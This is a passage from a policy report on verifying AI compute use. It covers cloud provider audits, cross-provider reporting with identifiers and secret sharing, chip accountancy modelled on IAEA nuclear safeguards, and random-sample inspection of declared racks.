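Encryption does little to hide these figures. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers keep their own encryption keys and offer "confidential computing", which seals off data inside the hardware even while the chips are processing it. The provider still has to know which chips it rented out and for how long to bill the customer.

### The compute provisioning audit

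Avellar and Grunewald turn these records into a regular report, which they call a compute provisioning audit. The first of the five providers in the earlier example, which rented the actor 600 H100s for 100 days, would gather its allocation logs and bills for the period, linked to the customer's account number, and add readings of utilization or power if it has them. It would then calculate the operations for each job with the formula given earlier, add up the customer's jobs, and compare their chip-hours with those on the bill. The bill shows 1.44 million chip-hours, so if the logged jobs account for only 1.2 million, either the chips were idle for the rest or the logs are missing a job. Twice a year, the provider would send BIS or an accredited auditor each customer's total, here about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, with the supporting records.

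Avellar and Grunewald assign all four steps to the provider, so the procedure is closer to self-reporting than to an independent audit. Comparing the jobs with the bill would catch careless mistakes. But a provider that wants to hide a customer can leave that customer out of both, and finding the omission would take outside evidence, such as an independent count of the provider's chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium. Because the method is relatively invasive, they suggest limiting it to customers in high-risk countries that use more than a set number of chip-hours per quarter.

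Reporting twice a year is also slow. If the actor starts its 100-day rental on 1 January, it finishes on 10 April, but the reporting period runs until 30 June. Egan and Heim propose that providers instead track chip-hours continuously, with warnings when a customer reaches, for example, 50% and 80% of a threshold. A provider could then act before the customer crosses the threshold, but only on the compute that the provider itself supplies.

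Avellar and Grunewald therefore think the audit would probably need a platform where providers share information, since an evader could spread its work over several providers at once. They model the platform on Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets American financial institutions tell one another about suspected money laundering without being held liable.

It would help for providers to share information with each other even if they all reported to BIS. BIS could add up a customer's rentals, but it would not receive reports of those below the reporting threshold, and it would learn of the others only months later. A provider that knew about a customer's other rentals could refuse the next one. The arrangement for banks is an imperfect model for this because it is voluntary and begins with a suspicion, and a customer that rents 600 chips and pays on time gives a provider little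 reason to be suspicious.

### What became of the earlier proposals

Microsoft had called for know-your-customer checks on AI compute before Egan and Heim worked out their scheme in 2023. They proposed a threshold around the number of operations used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were among the leading models of the time, and expected it to capture only a handful of models.

Heim and colleagues expanded on the idea in 2024. They described cloud providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, like airlines that check passengers' identities and deny boarding on a government's behalf. In their proposal, providers would protect models from theft, keep records of compute use, verify some of what customers claim, and cut off customers that break the rules. They also wanted the checks to cover American customers, since US policy at the time dealt only with foreign ones.

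The US government drafted reporting rules but did not finalize them. In January 2024, BIS proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. According to Lu, these reports would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses. In September 2024, BIS proposed quarterly reports from AI developers about training runs above 10^26 operations and about very large computing clusters. Neither proposal was final when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports in January 2025. The identity checks did not depend entirely on that order, because they were also based on one from Trump's first term. California's governor vetoed a bill that used a compute threshold to define which models it covered.

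### What governments collect now

The November 2026 rule revived know-your-customer checks by requiring chip suppliers to ask foreign data centers about their customers. It also introduced two kinds of report, but neither shows an actor's total compute use.

The monthly reports cover shipments to American-owned recipients in the five countries where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Exporters must file them by the first business day of the following month, according to Katten. BIS could learn from these reports that a data center received 10,000 chips, but not who rents them.

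The rule also requires suppliers that use its exemption for recommender systems to report to BIS. According to Katten, they must identify the customer, the aggregate TPP it receives and the checks they made. A regulator would want nearly the same information about every large customer, but BIS collects it only for recommender systems, which it does not consider the same threat to national security.

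Malaysia's government has even less information. On 1 December 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, he has asked the United States for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's AI chips, so that officials can register the equipment and monitor whether anyone ships it elsewhere.

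The Malaysian government plans to make data centers disclose how many AI chips they import and how much electricity they use. It expects to present a data center bill in 2027. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the duty to disclose will apply only to chips under US export controls. Officials could compare chip declarations with electricity use to find undeclared chips, but exempting other chips would weaken this check. If a data center declared 500 chips but drew enough power for 20,000, the operator could attribute the difference to exempt chips.

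The imports also do not show who uses the chips. Johari's ministry does not yet have details about data centers' customers in China but intends to collect them under the new requirements. The Straits Times also quotes Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, who says most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients and colocation landlords may know little about who ultimately uses the compute. He thinks Malaysia should start with a secure and confidential way for them to report.

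### Joining the reports

Suppose the actor with five providers, Northlake, has opened accounts under several names. As before, provider C has no chips of its own and leases the 600 it needs from D. All five providers report accurately, and D lists both the chips it supplies through C and those it rents to Northlake directly.

| Provider | Customer in the report | H100s | Where the chips come from |
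|---|---|---|---|
| A | Northlake Ltd | 600 | Its own |
| B | North Lake Research | 600 | Its own |
| C | Northlake Singapore | 600 | Leased from D |
| D | Northlake Ltd | 600 | Its own |
| D | Northlake Singapore, through C | 600 | Its own |
| E | Harbor Analytics | 600 | Its own |

A search for "Northlake Ltd" finds 1,200 chips. A search that accepts similar names finds 3,000, which is the correct total only because two errors of 600 chips cancel out. The search misses Harbor Analytics, a subsidiary with an unrelated name, and counts the chips that C leases from D twice. It would also pick up any unrelated business called Northlake. If the regulator matches the ultimate parents, it finds all six lines, which add up to 3,600 chips. Removing the double count then gives the correct total of 3,000.

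If an actor gave all its providers the same identification number, it would replace most of this guesswork. Tax numbers wouldn't work, because each subsidiary has its own and each country issues them separately. The financial industry uses an international code called the Legal Entity Identifier, whose register can also record a company's ultimate parent. But each subsidiary still has a separate code, so each line in the report would need two numbers, one for the customer and one for the actor it belongs to. Someone would have to use one of the tests of ownership and control to decide which companies share an actor number, and review that decision when a company's ownership changes.

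To remove double counts, the regulator needs to know where each reseller gets its chips. D and C could both put the same lease number in their reports, so that the regulator counts the chips only once. The regulator could also compare the chip-hours C leases with the chip-hours it rents out. In 30 days, C's 600 leased chips provide 432,000 chip-hours. If C reports renting out 400,000, the remaining 32,000 are probably idle time. If it reports 500,000, it must have chips from another source. If C reports nothing, the regulator still knows from D's report that it has 432,000 chip-hours left to trace to C's unknown customers.

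The reporting threshold has to be far below the limit the regulator wants to enforce. The table shows how many providers an actor would need to keep every rental below the reporting threshold, both for 758 H100s (just above 12 million TPP) and for the 3,000 in the example.

| Providers report customers above | Largest unreported rental | Providers needed to hide 758 H100s | Providers needed to hide 3,000 H100s |
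|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP | 757 H100s | 2 | 4 |
| 3 million TPP | 189 H100s | 5 | 16 |
| 600,000 TPP | 37 H100s | 21 | 82 |

An actor can easily find two providers, but signing contracts with 82 and coordinating work across them all would take a lot of time. The drawback is that many universities and small companies also rent more than 37 chips. Egan and Heim expect most customers to use either very little compute or enormous amounts, with few near a threshold. That may be true for their threshold, which only the largest developers would reach, but it is doubtful for one of 600,000 TPP. They are also describing customers who have no reason to split their orders.

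Customers could avoid a compute reporting threshold by splitting their usage across providers. Bank customers have done something similar. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by splitting their money across several days or accounts, which is called structuring. US law now makes structuring a crime. A compute rule could also ban splitting usage to avoid reports, but prosecutors would first need to find the customer's usage at each provider.

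A regulator could limit the burden with two thresholds. Above the lower threshold, providers would report only the identification numbers and chip-hours, which they could do automatically. The full investigation of owners, directors and purposes would begin at the higher threshold. Egan and Heim suggest a similar division for identity checks, with light checks for all cloud customers and comprehensive checks for those that use the most compute.

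### How the large trader rule works

US stock market regulation already has a system that uses one identification number per actor. A large investor can trade through many brokers, none of which sees all its orders. In 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 13h-1, the large trader rule, partly so that after a market disturbance it could reconstruct what such investors had done.

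Under the rule as adopted, a large trader is anyone whose transactions in exchange-listed securities reach 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a calendar month. The trader has to count its activity across all brokers and include the accounts of companies it controls. Once it reaches one of these levels, it registers with the SEC, receives an identification number, and gives each of its brokers the number and a list of the accounts it covers. The brokers attach the number to their transaction records and provide those records to the SEC on request.

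Suppose a trader must register with the SEC after buying 2 million shares in one day, and a fund buys 500,000 through each of five brokers. Each broker sees only a quarter of the threshold, but the fund has bought 2.5 million shares and must register. The SEC can then ask every broker for the trades under the fund's identification number and add them up. Brokers must be able to report transactions of as few as 100 shares, so splitting the orders into smaller pieces does not keep them out of the total.

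An equivalent rule for compute would require an actor to register once it had access to more than, say, 12 million TPP across all its providers. Northlake would have to register itself, because only Northlake knows about all five rentals. It would then give its registration number to each provider. The providers would include the number in their reports, even for small rentals, so the regulator would not need to search for similar names.

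The main weakness is that the actor has to register honestly. Brokers must look out for large traders that have not identified themselves, but each broker can see only its own accounts, so a fund that stays below the threshold at every broker might never attract attention. The SEC can also check records from the exchanges and clearing houses that stock trades pass through. Compute rentals have no such central record, and a provider and its customer can sign a contract that nobody else sees.

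A compulsory number would still make evasion easier to prove. Without one, a regulator has to find several of an actor's rentals before it can show wrongdoing. If Northlake had registered and then rented chips from provider E under the name Harbor Analytics without giving its number, that one account would be evidence of a violation.

### Adding figures without revealing them

Providers may not want competitors, or even the regulator, to know how much compute they supply to each customer. They can calculate a joint total without revealing their individual figures by splitting each figure into random pieces, called secret shares.

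Suppose providers A, B and C rent 600, 250 and 400 H100s to the same actor. They agree to add numbers on a scale that goes up to 9,999 and then starts again at 0, like a car's odometer. Each provider picks two random numbers between 0 and 9,999 and chooses a third so that all three add up to its own figure on this scale. A's numbers might add up to 20,600, which is 600 on the scale. Each provider keeps one number and sends one to each of the others.

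| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 3,127 | 8,450 | 9,023 | 600 |
| From B | 7,316 | 1,902 | 1,032 | 250 |
| From C | 5,048 | 6,671 | 8,681 | 400 |
| Sum on the scale | 5,491 | 7,023 | 8,736 | 1,250 |

The providers then announce the sums in the bottom row, which add up to 21,250. This appears on the scale as 1,250, the correct total. That total is equivalent to 19.8 million TPP, well above 12 million, although no single provider supplies that much.

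B has seen only one of A's shares, 8,450, which would be equally likely whatever A's figure was. B can still work out from the total that A and C together supply 1,000 chips. If B and C shared their figures, they could subtract them from the total to get A's 600, so the method needs at least three providers and protects them better when there are more. A more complex calculation could reveal whether the total exceeds the threshold without revealing the total itself.

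The method does not prevent providers from lying. If A enters 0 instead of 600, its three numbers look just as random, but the total is 650 chips, or 10.3 million TPP, so the actor appears to be below the threshold. With ordinary reports, the regulator might notice that A's figure was implausible, but here it sees only the total. One remedy is for each provider to deposit a digital fingerprint of its figure before the calculation. An auditor could later pick a provider at random, have it reveal the figure, and compare that with the fingerprint and the provider's bills. This would make it risky for a provider to enter a figure that differs from its records, but it would not reveal rentals that the records also omit.

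The providers also have to know whose compute they are adding up. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names on both their customer lists without revealing the others. Its basic form finds only exact matches, so it would treat "Northlake Ltd" and "North Lake Research" as different customers. The identification number would solve this if the actor uses it with every provider.

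### Objections and replies

An AI developer's compute use is a trade secret. A competitor that saw a sudden increase in chip-hours could infer that a new model was in training and estimate its size. US antitrust law may also restrict what competing providers can share. Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on this, and note that US antitrust authorities have said a well-designed system for sharing information about cyber threats is unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Secret shares would help with both concerns. So would reporting directly to a regulator, though one database of every developer's compute use would be an attractive target for spies. It would be safer for the regulator to receive only totals and leave the detailed logs with the providers until an auditor needs them.

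Critics also worry about government surveillance. Chip-hours and network layouts reveal far less than a customer's code, but a regulator that found these figures inconclusive might demand more. The January 2024 proposal would already have required providers to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks, and Lu notes that the draft didn't specify how to determine this. Lu thinks such a requirement would involve the model's inputs and training data as well as its compute use. A rule about total compute doesn't need information about inputs or training data, so lawmakers could prohibit collecting it. Low thresholds are harder to defend against the surveillance objection because they put many harmless customers in a government database.

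The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, would limit what the US government could demand, but courts generally do not extend its protection to business records that people create by dealing with a company. In 1979, the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not protect the phone numbers a person had dialed, which the court distinguished from the content of the calls. Lu argues that usage logs and purchases of compute resemble the dialed numbers, while encrypted data resembles the content of the calls. In 2018, the court did protect records of where a person's cell phone had been, partly because people can hardly avoid creating them. A company's monthly chip-hours seem much less revealing than location records, so Lu's distinction would probably hold, though it rests on analogies with phones and email.

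The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, including some compulsory reports. Courts are more lenient if the information is purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide. Lu expects this leniency to cover a report of when a training run took place and how much compute it used. Requiring a provider's opinion about whether a model is dangerous would face a stricter test, and an order to build software that decrypts customers' data would probably be unconstitutional. By the same reasoning, requiring chip-hours would be legally safer than requiring FLOP when the provider has to guess the utilization, and the regulator could make that estimate itself.

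Finally, customers could move to countries with fewer rules. Egan and Heim acknowledge that if the United States acted alone, it could drive away the customers who care most about privacy, and Heim and colleagues say the success of their scheme depends on several countries adopting it. Egan and Heim propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fail to meet them. They also note that the United States could threaten to withhold chips. The November 2026 rule uses this leverage by tying supplies of American chips to checks on a data center's customers. It has much less effect on data centers that use chips from elsewhere, which Malaysia's plan would also leave out of the declarations.

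## Accounting for chips the way inspectors account for nuclear material

A cloud provider that leaves a customer out of both its logs and its bills still needs chips to serve that customer. If a regulator knows how many chips the provider has, the regulator can ask what all of them were doing. To keep an accurate count, the regulator has to track chips as the provider receives, ships, loses and discards them. Inspectors have worked on the same problem with nuclear material since 1962, when the IAEA made its first field inspection.

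### How nuclear material accountancy works

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons sign agreements that let the IAEA verify that they do not use their nuclear material to make such weapons. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the model for these agreements. It covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, on its territory or "under its control anywhere". Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, the state sends an initial report that lists all of this material. The IAEA builds an inventory from this report and keeps it current with later reports and its own checks.

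Operators keep their accounts by area. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) defines a material balance area as one where it is possible to determine the quantity in every transfer in or out, and also the stock inside. The area can be a whole plant, part of one, or a group of small sites. From time to time, the operator takes stock and calculates:

unaccounted-for quantity = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

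Here, receipts include every other increase, such as plutonium that forms in a reactor, and shipments include every other decrease, such as measured waste. A positive result means the operator found less material than the books show.

At most reactors and fuel stores, the material stays inside fuel assemblies that inspectors can count and identify, so the unaccounted-for quantity should be zero. Any other result points to a problem such as a bookkeeping mistake. Plants that process powders, gases or solutions have to weigh and sample their material, and small measurement errors mean the result is rarely zero. Inspectors investigate if it is more than two or three standard deviations (each roughly the size of a typical error) from zero, depending on how many false alarms they will accept.

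Inspectors also need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA calls this a significant quantity, the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture.

### The problem with large reprocessing plants

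A reprocessing plant separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The IAEA expects the balance at such a plant to have a standard deviation of 1%, compared with 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant. For a plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

If the errors follow a normal distribution and inspectors accept a 1% chance of a false alarm, they can raise the alarm only when the balance shows more than about 186 kg missing. Someone who removes 8 kg over the year has a 1.3% chance of setting it off, compared with 1% if nothing were taken. The chance of detection reaches 50% only if the loss is about 186 kg, or 23 significant quantities. The thief does not need to falsify any records, because the missing plutonium looks like measurement error.

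One remedy is to close the balance more often. In a month, the same plant separates about 667 kg, and 1% of that is less than 7 kg. If someone took 8 kg in one month, the chance of an alarm would rise to about 13%. But with twelve tests a year, there is an 11% chance of at least one false alarm. A thief could also take two-thirds of a kilogram each month instead. Adding up the months helps only partly, because a badly calibrated instrument makes the same error each time. These figures are optimistic, since they assume that the plant can measure the plutonium in its tanks and pipes just as well every month.

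The IAEA calls its version of this "near-real-time accountancy." The operator keeps detailed records of each item, including estimates for material inside equipment that it cannot measure, and makes them available almost immediately. Inspectors also take their own measurements, which can expose falsified figures, and track the unaccounted-for quantity over several periods to look for trends. Seals and cameras help show whether material has bypassed the measurements. These measures make measurement error harder to exploit, but they don't eliminate it.

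### A balance for chips

Chips are more like fuel assemblies than dissolved plutonium, because an inspector can count them and read their serial numbers. Each data center could be a balance area. Imagine an operator that starts the year with 100,000 H100s, receives 40,000 and retires or resells 5,000. It should have 135,000 left, but a count finds 131,000:

100,000 + 40,000 − 5,000 − 131,000 = 4,000 missing

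The missing chips total 63 million TPP, more than five times the US rule of November 2026's threshold of 12 million TPP, or 758 H100s. The rule covers capacity supplied to restricted companies, so the missing chips alone do not show that anyone broke it.

If the records could be wrong by at most 1%, or 1,350 chips, then at least 2,650 of the 4,000 chips that appear to be missing really are. If 1% is instead one standard deviation, as at the plutonium plant, the 4,000 chips are 2.96 standard deviations from zero. An inspector would investigate if the threshold were two standard deviations, but not if it were three. The 1% error alone is also larger than 758 chips. To reduce it to 758, this operator would need records accurate to 0.56%, and an operator with a million chips would need records accurate to 0.08%.

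But a regulator should hold chips to the standard for fuel assemblies, where the unaccounted-for quantity should be zero, rather than accept the 1% error that inspectors have to accept for plutonium. Errors in chip records have individual causes, such as a mistyped serial number or a server listed twice, so the regulator can ask for the serial numbers of all 4,000 missing chips and an explanation for each. Inspectors would still have to check the 131,000, which they could do by examining a random sample.

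The figure of 758 H100s is also a weaker measure than the IAEA's significant quantities, which are based on what it takes to make a bomb. The US figure is a legal threshold and doesn't mark the point where any particular capability becomes possible. A regulator could instead base a quantity on the work it wants to detect. At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 1.25 × 10^22 operations a year, so it takes about 800 H100s to perform 10^25 operations in a year and 8,000 to perform 10^26.

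Inspectors also have to decide how often to take stock. The IAEA bases this partly on how long someone would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. It estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium that is already metal, and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. Diverted chips need no conversion and can be used as soon as someone plugs them in. The 4,000 missing H100s would take about 73 days to perform 10^25 operations, so an annual count could come months too late, and even quarterly counts would leave just enough time for such a run to finish between them.

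### Falsifying the chip balance

An operator that wanted to hide the 4,000 chips could report them as broken. The IAEA warns of the same trick with nuclear waste, where an operator overstates how much it has thrown away so that its records balance. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a US research center, that helps test such a claim. Its staff replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips per year. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, so it would need to explain a claim of 4,500 failures. However, the rate is based on only about five replacements a year, and failure rates may differ at data centers that use their chips more heavily.

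Nuclear inspectors stop tracking material only once they determine that it has been used up, or has become too diluted or too hard to recover to matter. An equivalent rule for chips would keep a retired chip in its owner's account until someone witnessed its destruction or a new owner added it to their own account. Otherwise, an owner could report a chip as retired after only moving it to another building.

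A company that is short of chips at one data center could also borrow servers from another before the count and return them afterwards. Each site would seem to have the right number, but the total would be too high. A regulator could prevent this by counting all of a company's sites on the same day, or by comparing serial numbers between sites.

### Matching sellers' and buyers' records

The balance also fails if the operator does not record some chips when they arrive. In the table below, the buyer receives 40,000 chips in both cases but records only 36,000 in the second.

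| | Buyer records all receipts | Buyer omits 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Receipts in buyer's records | 40,000 | 36,000 |
| Retired or resold | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Stock expected | 135,000 | 131,000 |
| Stock found | 131,000 | 131,000 |
| Missing from the balance | 4,000 | 0 |
| Shipments in sellers' records | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Difference between sellers and buyer | 0 | 4,000 |

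In the second case, the buyer's accounts balance and the sellers' records show ordinary sales, so a regulator will find the missing chips only by comparing the two.

The IAEA does this for nuclear material and calls it transit matching. It pairs each shipment, including those between countries, with the corresponding receipt, and twice a year it sends states the results with requests for further information. It also compares quantities. If the sender states that a drum contains 100 kg of uranium oxide and the recipient measures 95 kg, they have to explain the 5 kg difference.

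With chips, a regulator could match individual serial numbers. This would catch errors that cancel out in the totals, such as one seller omitting a shipment and another listing the same number of chips twice. Some mismatches would be innocent. For example, a seller might record a shipment on 30 December that the buyer receives on 4 January, but the serial numbers would then appear in the buyer's next report.

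Matching buyers' records against sellers' fails if the two sides collude. A reseller that buys 10,000 chips could sell 6,000 to the actor openly and 4,000 secretly, with both leaving the secret sale out of their records. The regulator would then need the records of the distributor that supplied the reseller. If these show that the reseller received 10,000 chips, but it recorded selling only 6,000 and its warehouse is empty, it has to explain the other 4,000. Every firm that handles chips therefore needs its own balance of chips received, sold and held, including the many small resellers that are hardest to supervise.

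Avellar and Grunewald propose a limited version for US exports. An auditor would take a random sample of chips and compare the export license with the invoice, the carrier's tracking data, and the recipient's warehouse records. They rate this method's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents, and they expect it to work mainly against less sophisticated evaders. US law also covers foreign firms that resell the chips, but auditors may need those firms' governments to cooperate to see their records.

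BIS has some of the data it would need for a wider system. Export filings and license applications contain quantities and recipients, but as Avellar and Grunewald point out, these show what exporters have shipped rather than what a data center has now. US recordkeeping rules do not generally require inventory logs, but data centers that BIS has approved in advance as trusted recipients must keep them and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a central registry of serial numbers and owners, and note that it would need help from foreign governments to include chips that companies re-export from third countries.

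### A balance of operations

An actor that rents all its compute has no chips of its own to count. For the actor with five providers, the chip balance applies to the providers instead and gives an upper limit on the compute they could have supplied to all their customers combined. A provider with 10,000 H100s, for example, could have supplied at most 14.4 million chip-hours over 60 days.

Inspectors can apply the same reasoning to the work that chips do, an approach Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of what its chips have done, and a verifier checks parts of it, for example by rerunning samples of the declared workloads in a second data center that both sides trust. The first data center then tries to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart say this last step is far from trivial for most methods of checking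 workloads.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that uses sensors such as power meters to estimate how much computing took place. Verifiers would re-run samples of the declared workloads to confirm that they are genuine, then compare the total computing declared with the estimate. Sensors could be added to data centers with existing chips, but the method probably needs a separate trusted cluster for the analysis, and some technical problems remain unsolved.

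Suppose the sensors at the data center with 10,000 H100s indicate 40% utilization over the 60 days, or about 2.05 × 10^25 operations. The operator declares a training run of 10^25 operations and another 0.5 × 10^25 for serving users, and both declarations pass the checks. That leaves 0.55 × 10^25 operations unexplained.

Recomputation could explain nearly all of the unexplained operations if the operator calculated its declared 10^25 from the model's design. Running every forward pass twice would raise the total to 1.33 × 10^25. If machine failures then forced the operator to repeat an eighth of that work, the chips would have performed 1.5 × 10^25 operations, leaving 0.05 × 10^25 unexplained. But an operator that did none of this could make the same claim and hide a second training run of 0.5 × 10^25.

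A verifier can test part of the claim by re-running a sample of the training code and measuring how many operations it takes. This would show whether the declared code recalculates the forward pass, but not how often machines failed. To check the failures, the verifier would need the failure logs and the saved states from which the run restarted. The operator could also submit deliberately wasteful code after training with a faster version. Baker and colleagues list two relevant problems for further research: detecting code designed to deceive a partial re-run, and estimating the best utilization a given workload could have reached. With a reliable estimate of that utilization, a verifier could work out how much chip time the operator might have saved, whatever code it submitted.

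Accounting for operations therefore has the same difficulty as accounting for material at the plutonium plant, because nobody can count them one by one. At 40% utilization, the 131,000 H100s from the chip balance perform about 1.6 × 10^27 operations a year. One percent of this is 1.6 × 10^25, more than the EU's threshold for a single model, and the uncertainty about utilization alone is likely to be much larger than 1%.

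Physical barriers can help where the balance is too imprecise, as they do with plutonium. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. For example, a group of 128 could have fast internal connections and an external connection just fast enough to send text to users, which would be too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large distributed training run. The verifier would still not know exactly how the chips were used in their spare hours, but large-scale training would be a much less likely explanation.

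### How well the analogy holds

Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in some ways. They can be counted individually, have serial numbers, and come from a few manufacturers. Scher and Thiergart consider the supply chain narrow enough to monitor. Wear alone also removes few chips. If the 0.45% annual replacement rate held for ten years, more than 95% of the chips would still be working, though the rate might well rise as they age.

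The main weakness is the opening stock. No government has an equivalent of the IAEA's initial report for the AI chips that companies have already bought, moved and resold. The balance detects changes in a stock, so it can't correct an error in the starting figure. If the operator in the example began with 105,000 chips but declared 100,000, it could keep the other 5,000 at an undeclared site and its accounts would still balance every year.

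Scher and Thiergart would establish a starting point through declarations and inspections, or by monitoring the factories where chips are made. Declarations cover existing chips, but they depend on owners being honest or inspectors finding the chips that owners leave out. Monitoring factories would produce a reliable record of new chips from the time they are made. The IAEA's accounting has a similar starting point, since its full procedures apply only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched.

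A registry that began at the factory would take years to cover most of an actor's compute. If the operator keeps receiving 40,000 new chips a year and retiring 5,000 old ones, the registry would cover 30% of the operator's chips after one year and 59% after three. Its share of computing power would grow faster if the new chips were more powerful, reaching about 76% of the operator's aggregate TPP after three years if, for example, B200s were replacing H100s. The 85,000 unregistered H100s would still be 112 times the US rule's threshold.

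## Checking declarations by inspecting a random sample

A chip balance depends on a count of the chips at each site, which inspectors have to check. They don't have time to test every server in a large data center, but they can test a random sample. A short formula gives the required sample size.

### The sample-size rule

Suppose an operator declares N racks (cabinets of servers) and d of them are false, because they are missing, empty or full of equipment that doesn't work. Inspectors pick n racks at random. Any one false rack has a chance of n/N of being in the sample, and so a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping. If each false rack's chance were independent of the others, the probability that all of them escape would be

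(1 − n/N)^d

Inspectors set this equal to b, the risk they accept of missing the violation, and solve for n:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

Take 2,000 declared racks, of which 20 are false. For a 90% chance of finding at least one false rack, b is 0.1:

n = 2,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/20)) ≈ 217.5

The inspectors round up and visit 218 racks.

The IAEA (1982) gives the same rule in a statistical manual, except that it writes d as M/x, where M is the amount of nuclear material that would matter and x is the average amount in one item. In its worked example, a fuel plant has 12,000 items with 20 kg of uranium each, and inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg. A thief would have to empty 75 items to take that much, so the inspectors check 470.

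The rule is slightly too cautious because it treats the chances as independent when they are not. An exact calculation for the racks gives a sample size of 217 instead of 218. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact method saves at most three samples in cases relevant to nuclear inspections.

If all 218 racks in the sample pass, the inspectors know that there was at most a one in ten chance of this result if 20 or more racks were false. They have not proved that the other 1,782 are genuine.

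The rule also counts a single false rack as a detection, but real inventories contain honest mistakes. If clerks entered ten of the 2,000 racks wrongly, a sample of 218 would have a 68% chance of including at least one. A failed check should therefore lead to more checks before anyone makes an accusation. IAEA inspectors do this with a "follow-up sampling plan", which they calculate after finding a defect.

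### Why small violations need large samples

The number of false racks that would matter has a large effect on the work. For 2,000 racks and a 90% chance of detection, the rule gives:

| False racks that would matter | Racks to inspect | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 90% |
| 5 | 739 | 37% |
| 10 | 412 | 21% |
| 20 | 218 | 11% |
| 100 | 46 | 2% |

Five of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks are enough to pass the 12 million TPP threshold in the US rule of November 2026. If the declared racks were of this type, inspectors would have to check more than a third of them to detect the loss of five. For a list of 20,000, that share is 7,381 racks. If the regulator only needed to detect that 1% of the list was false, inspectors would have to check 229 racks from the longer list, barely more than from the shorter one. Sampling therefore works much better for limits that scale with the operator's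 size than for fixed limits.

Inspectors can check fewer racks per visit if they accept a lower chance of detection. The IAEA's glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common low, medium and high detection probabilities. If 20 of 2,000 racks are false, these require samples of 23, 69 and 218 racks. A regulator could check 69 racks every quarter, drawing a new sample each time. An operator that kept its 20 false racks all year would then have about a 50% chance of being caught on the first visit and a 94% chance of being caught by the end of the year.

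Inspectors can also save work by grouping items of similar size. For example, a list might contain 1,000 racks with 72 B200s each and 1,000 servers with eight H100s each. Falsifying five racks or 95 servers would hide 12 million TPP. If the inspectors treated all 2,000 items alike, they would have to plan for the worst case of five false items and check 739. If they applied the rule to each group separately, they would need to check only 370 racks and 24 servers.

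Splitting a violation between the groups doesn't help an operator escape detection. If it falsifies three racks and 38 servers, it has a 25% chance of getting the racks past the inspectors and a 40% chance of getting the servers past them, but only about a 10% chance of getting both past. The IAEA's manual proves this in general and tests it on a plant with seven groups of items. Three ways of spreading the theft gave the thief a 4.3% to 4.9% chance of escaping, just below the 5% the inspectors had accepted. The manual also models the inspection as a game in which the thief picks the best hiding places, and arrives at nearly the same sample sizes.

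Grouping data centers by risk is less safe, because an operator that learned of the grouping would put its false racks where the checks are lightest. For example, a regulator might want a 90% chance of detection in countries known for smuggling and settle for 20% elsewhere, so the operator would face only a 20% chance by placing the racks elsewhere. The regulator should keep the lower level high enough to deter and avoid publishing which sites belong to which group.

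### Sampling across many providers

Suppose the 2,000 racks are spread over 40 sites with 50 racks each. A random sample of 218 will usually include racks at every site, so the inspectors have to visit all 40. Picking five sites at random and checking all 250 racks there would take fewer trips. But if the 20 false racks are all at one site, the inspectors would have only a five in 40 chance, or 12.5%, of visiting it, even though they check more racks. The rule works only if they draw individual racks from the whole list.

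Drawing a random sample from all the machines an actor uses requires a list shared across providers, because an auditor working from one provider's inventory can't sample the others. Before sending inspectors, the regulator can also check the shared list for serial numbers that two providers have both declared. Cloud providers may move a customer's work among their machines from day to day, so no fixed set of racks belongs to the actor. Inspectors can then sample a provider's whole stock to check that the machines exist, but they still need the provider's logs to determine which customer used which machines.

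Providers should also have to submit the list before they know which racks the inspectors will choose. At some nuclear fuel plants, operators send data to an electronic "mailbox" in near real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates to compare the data with what they find. The operator can't change its declaration after learning of a visit. Data centers could similarly submit a daily file of serial numbers and rack positions. The notice before an inspection has to be shorter than the time it takes to truck in servers from elsewhere.

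Separate providers could also lend each other servers before a count. The IAEA guards against this by inspecting several facilities at the same time or within a short period. Doing this at 40 sites would take many inspectors. At fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA can use short-notice random inspections instead.

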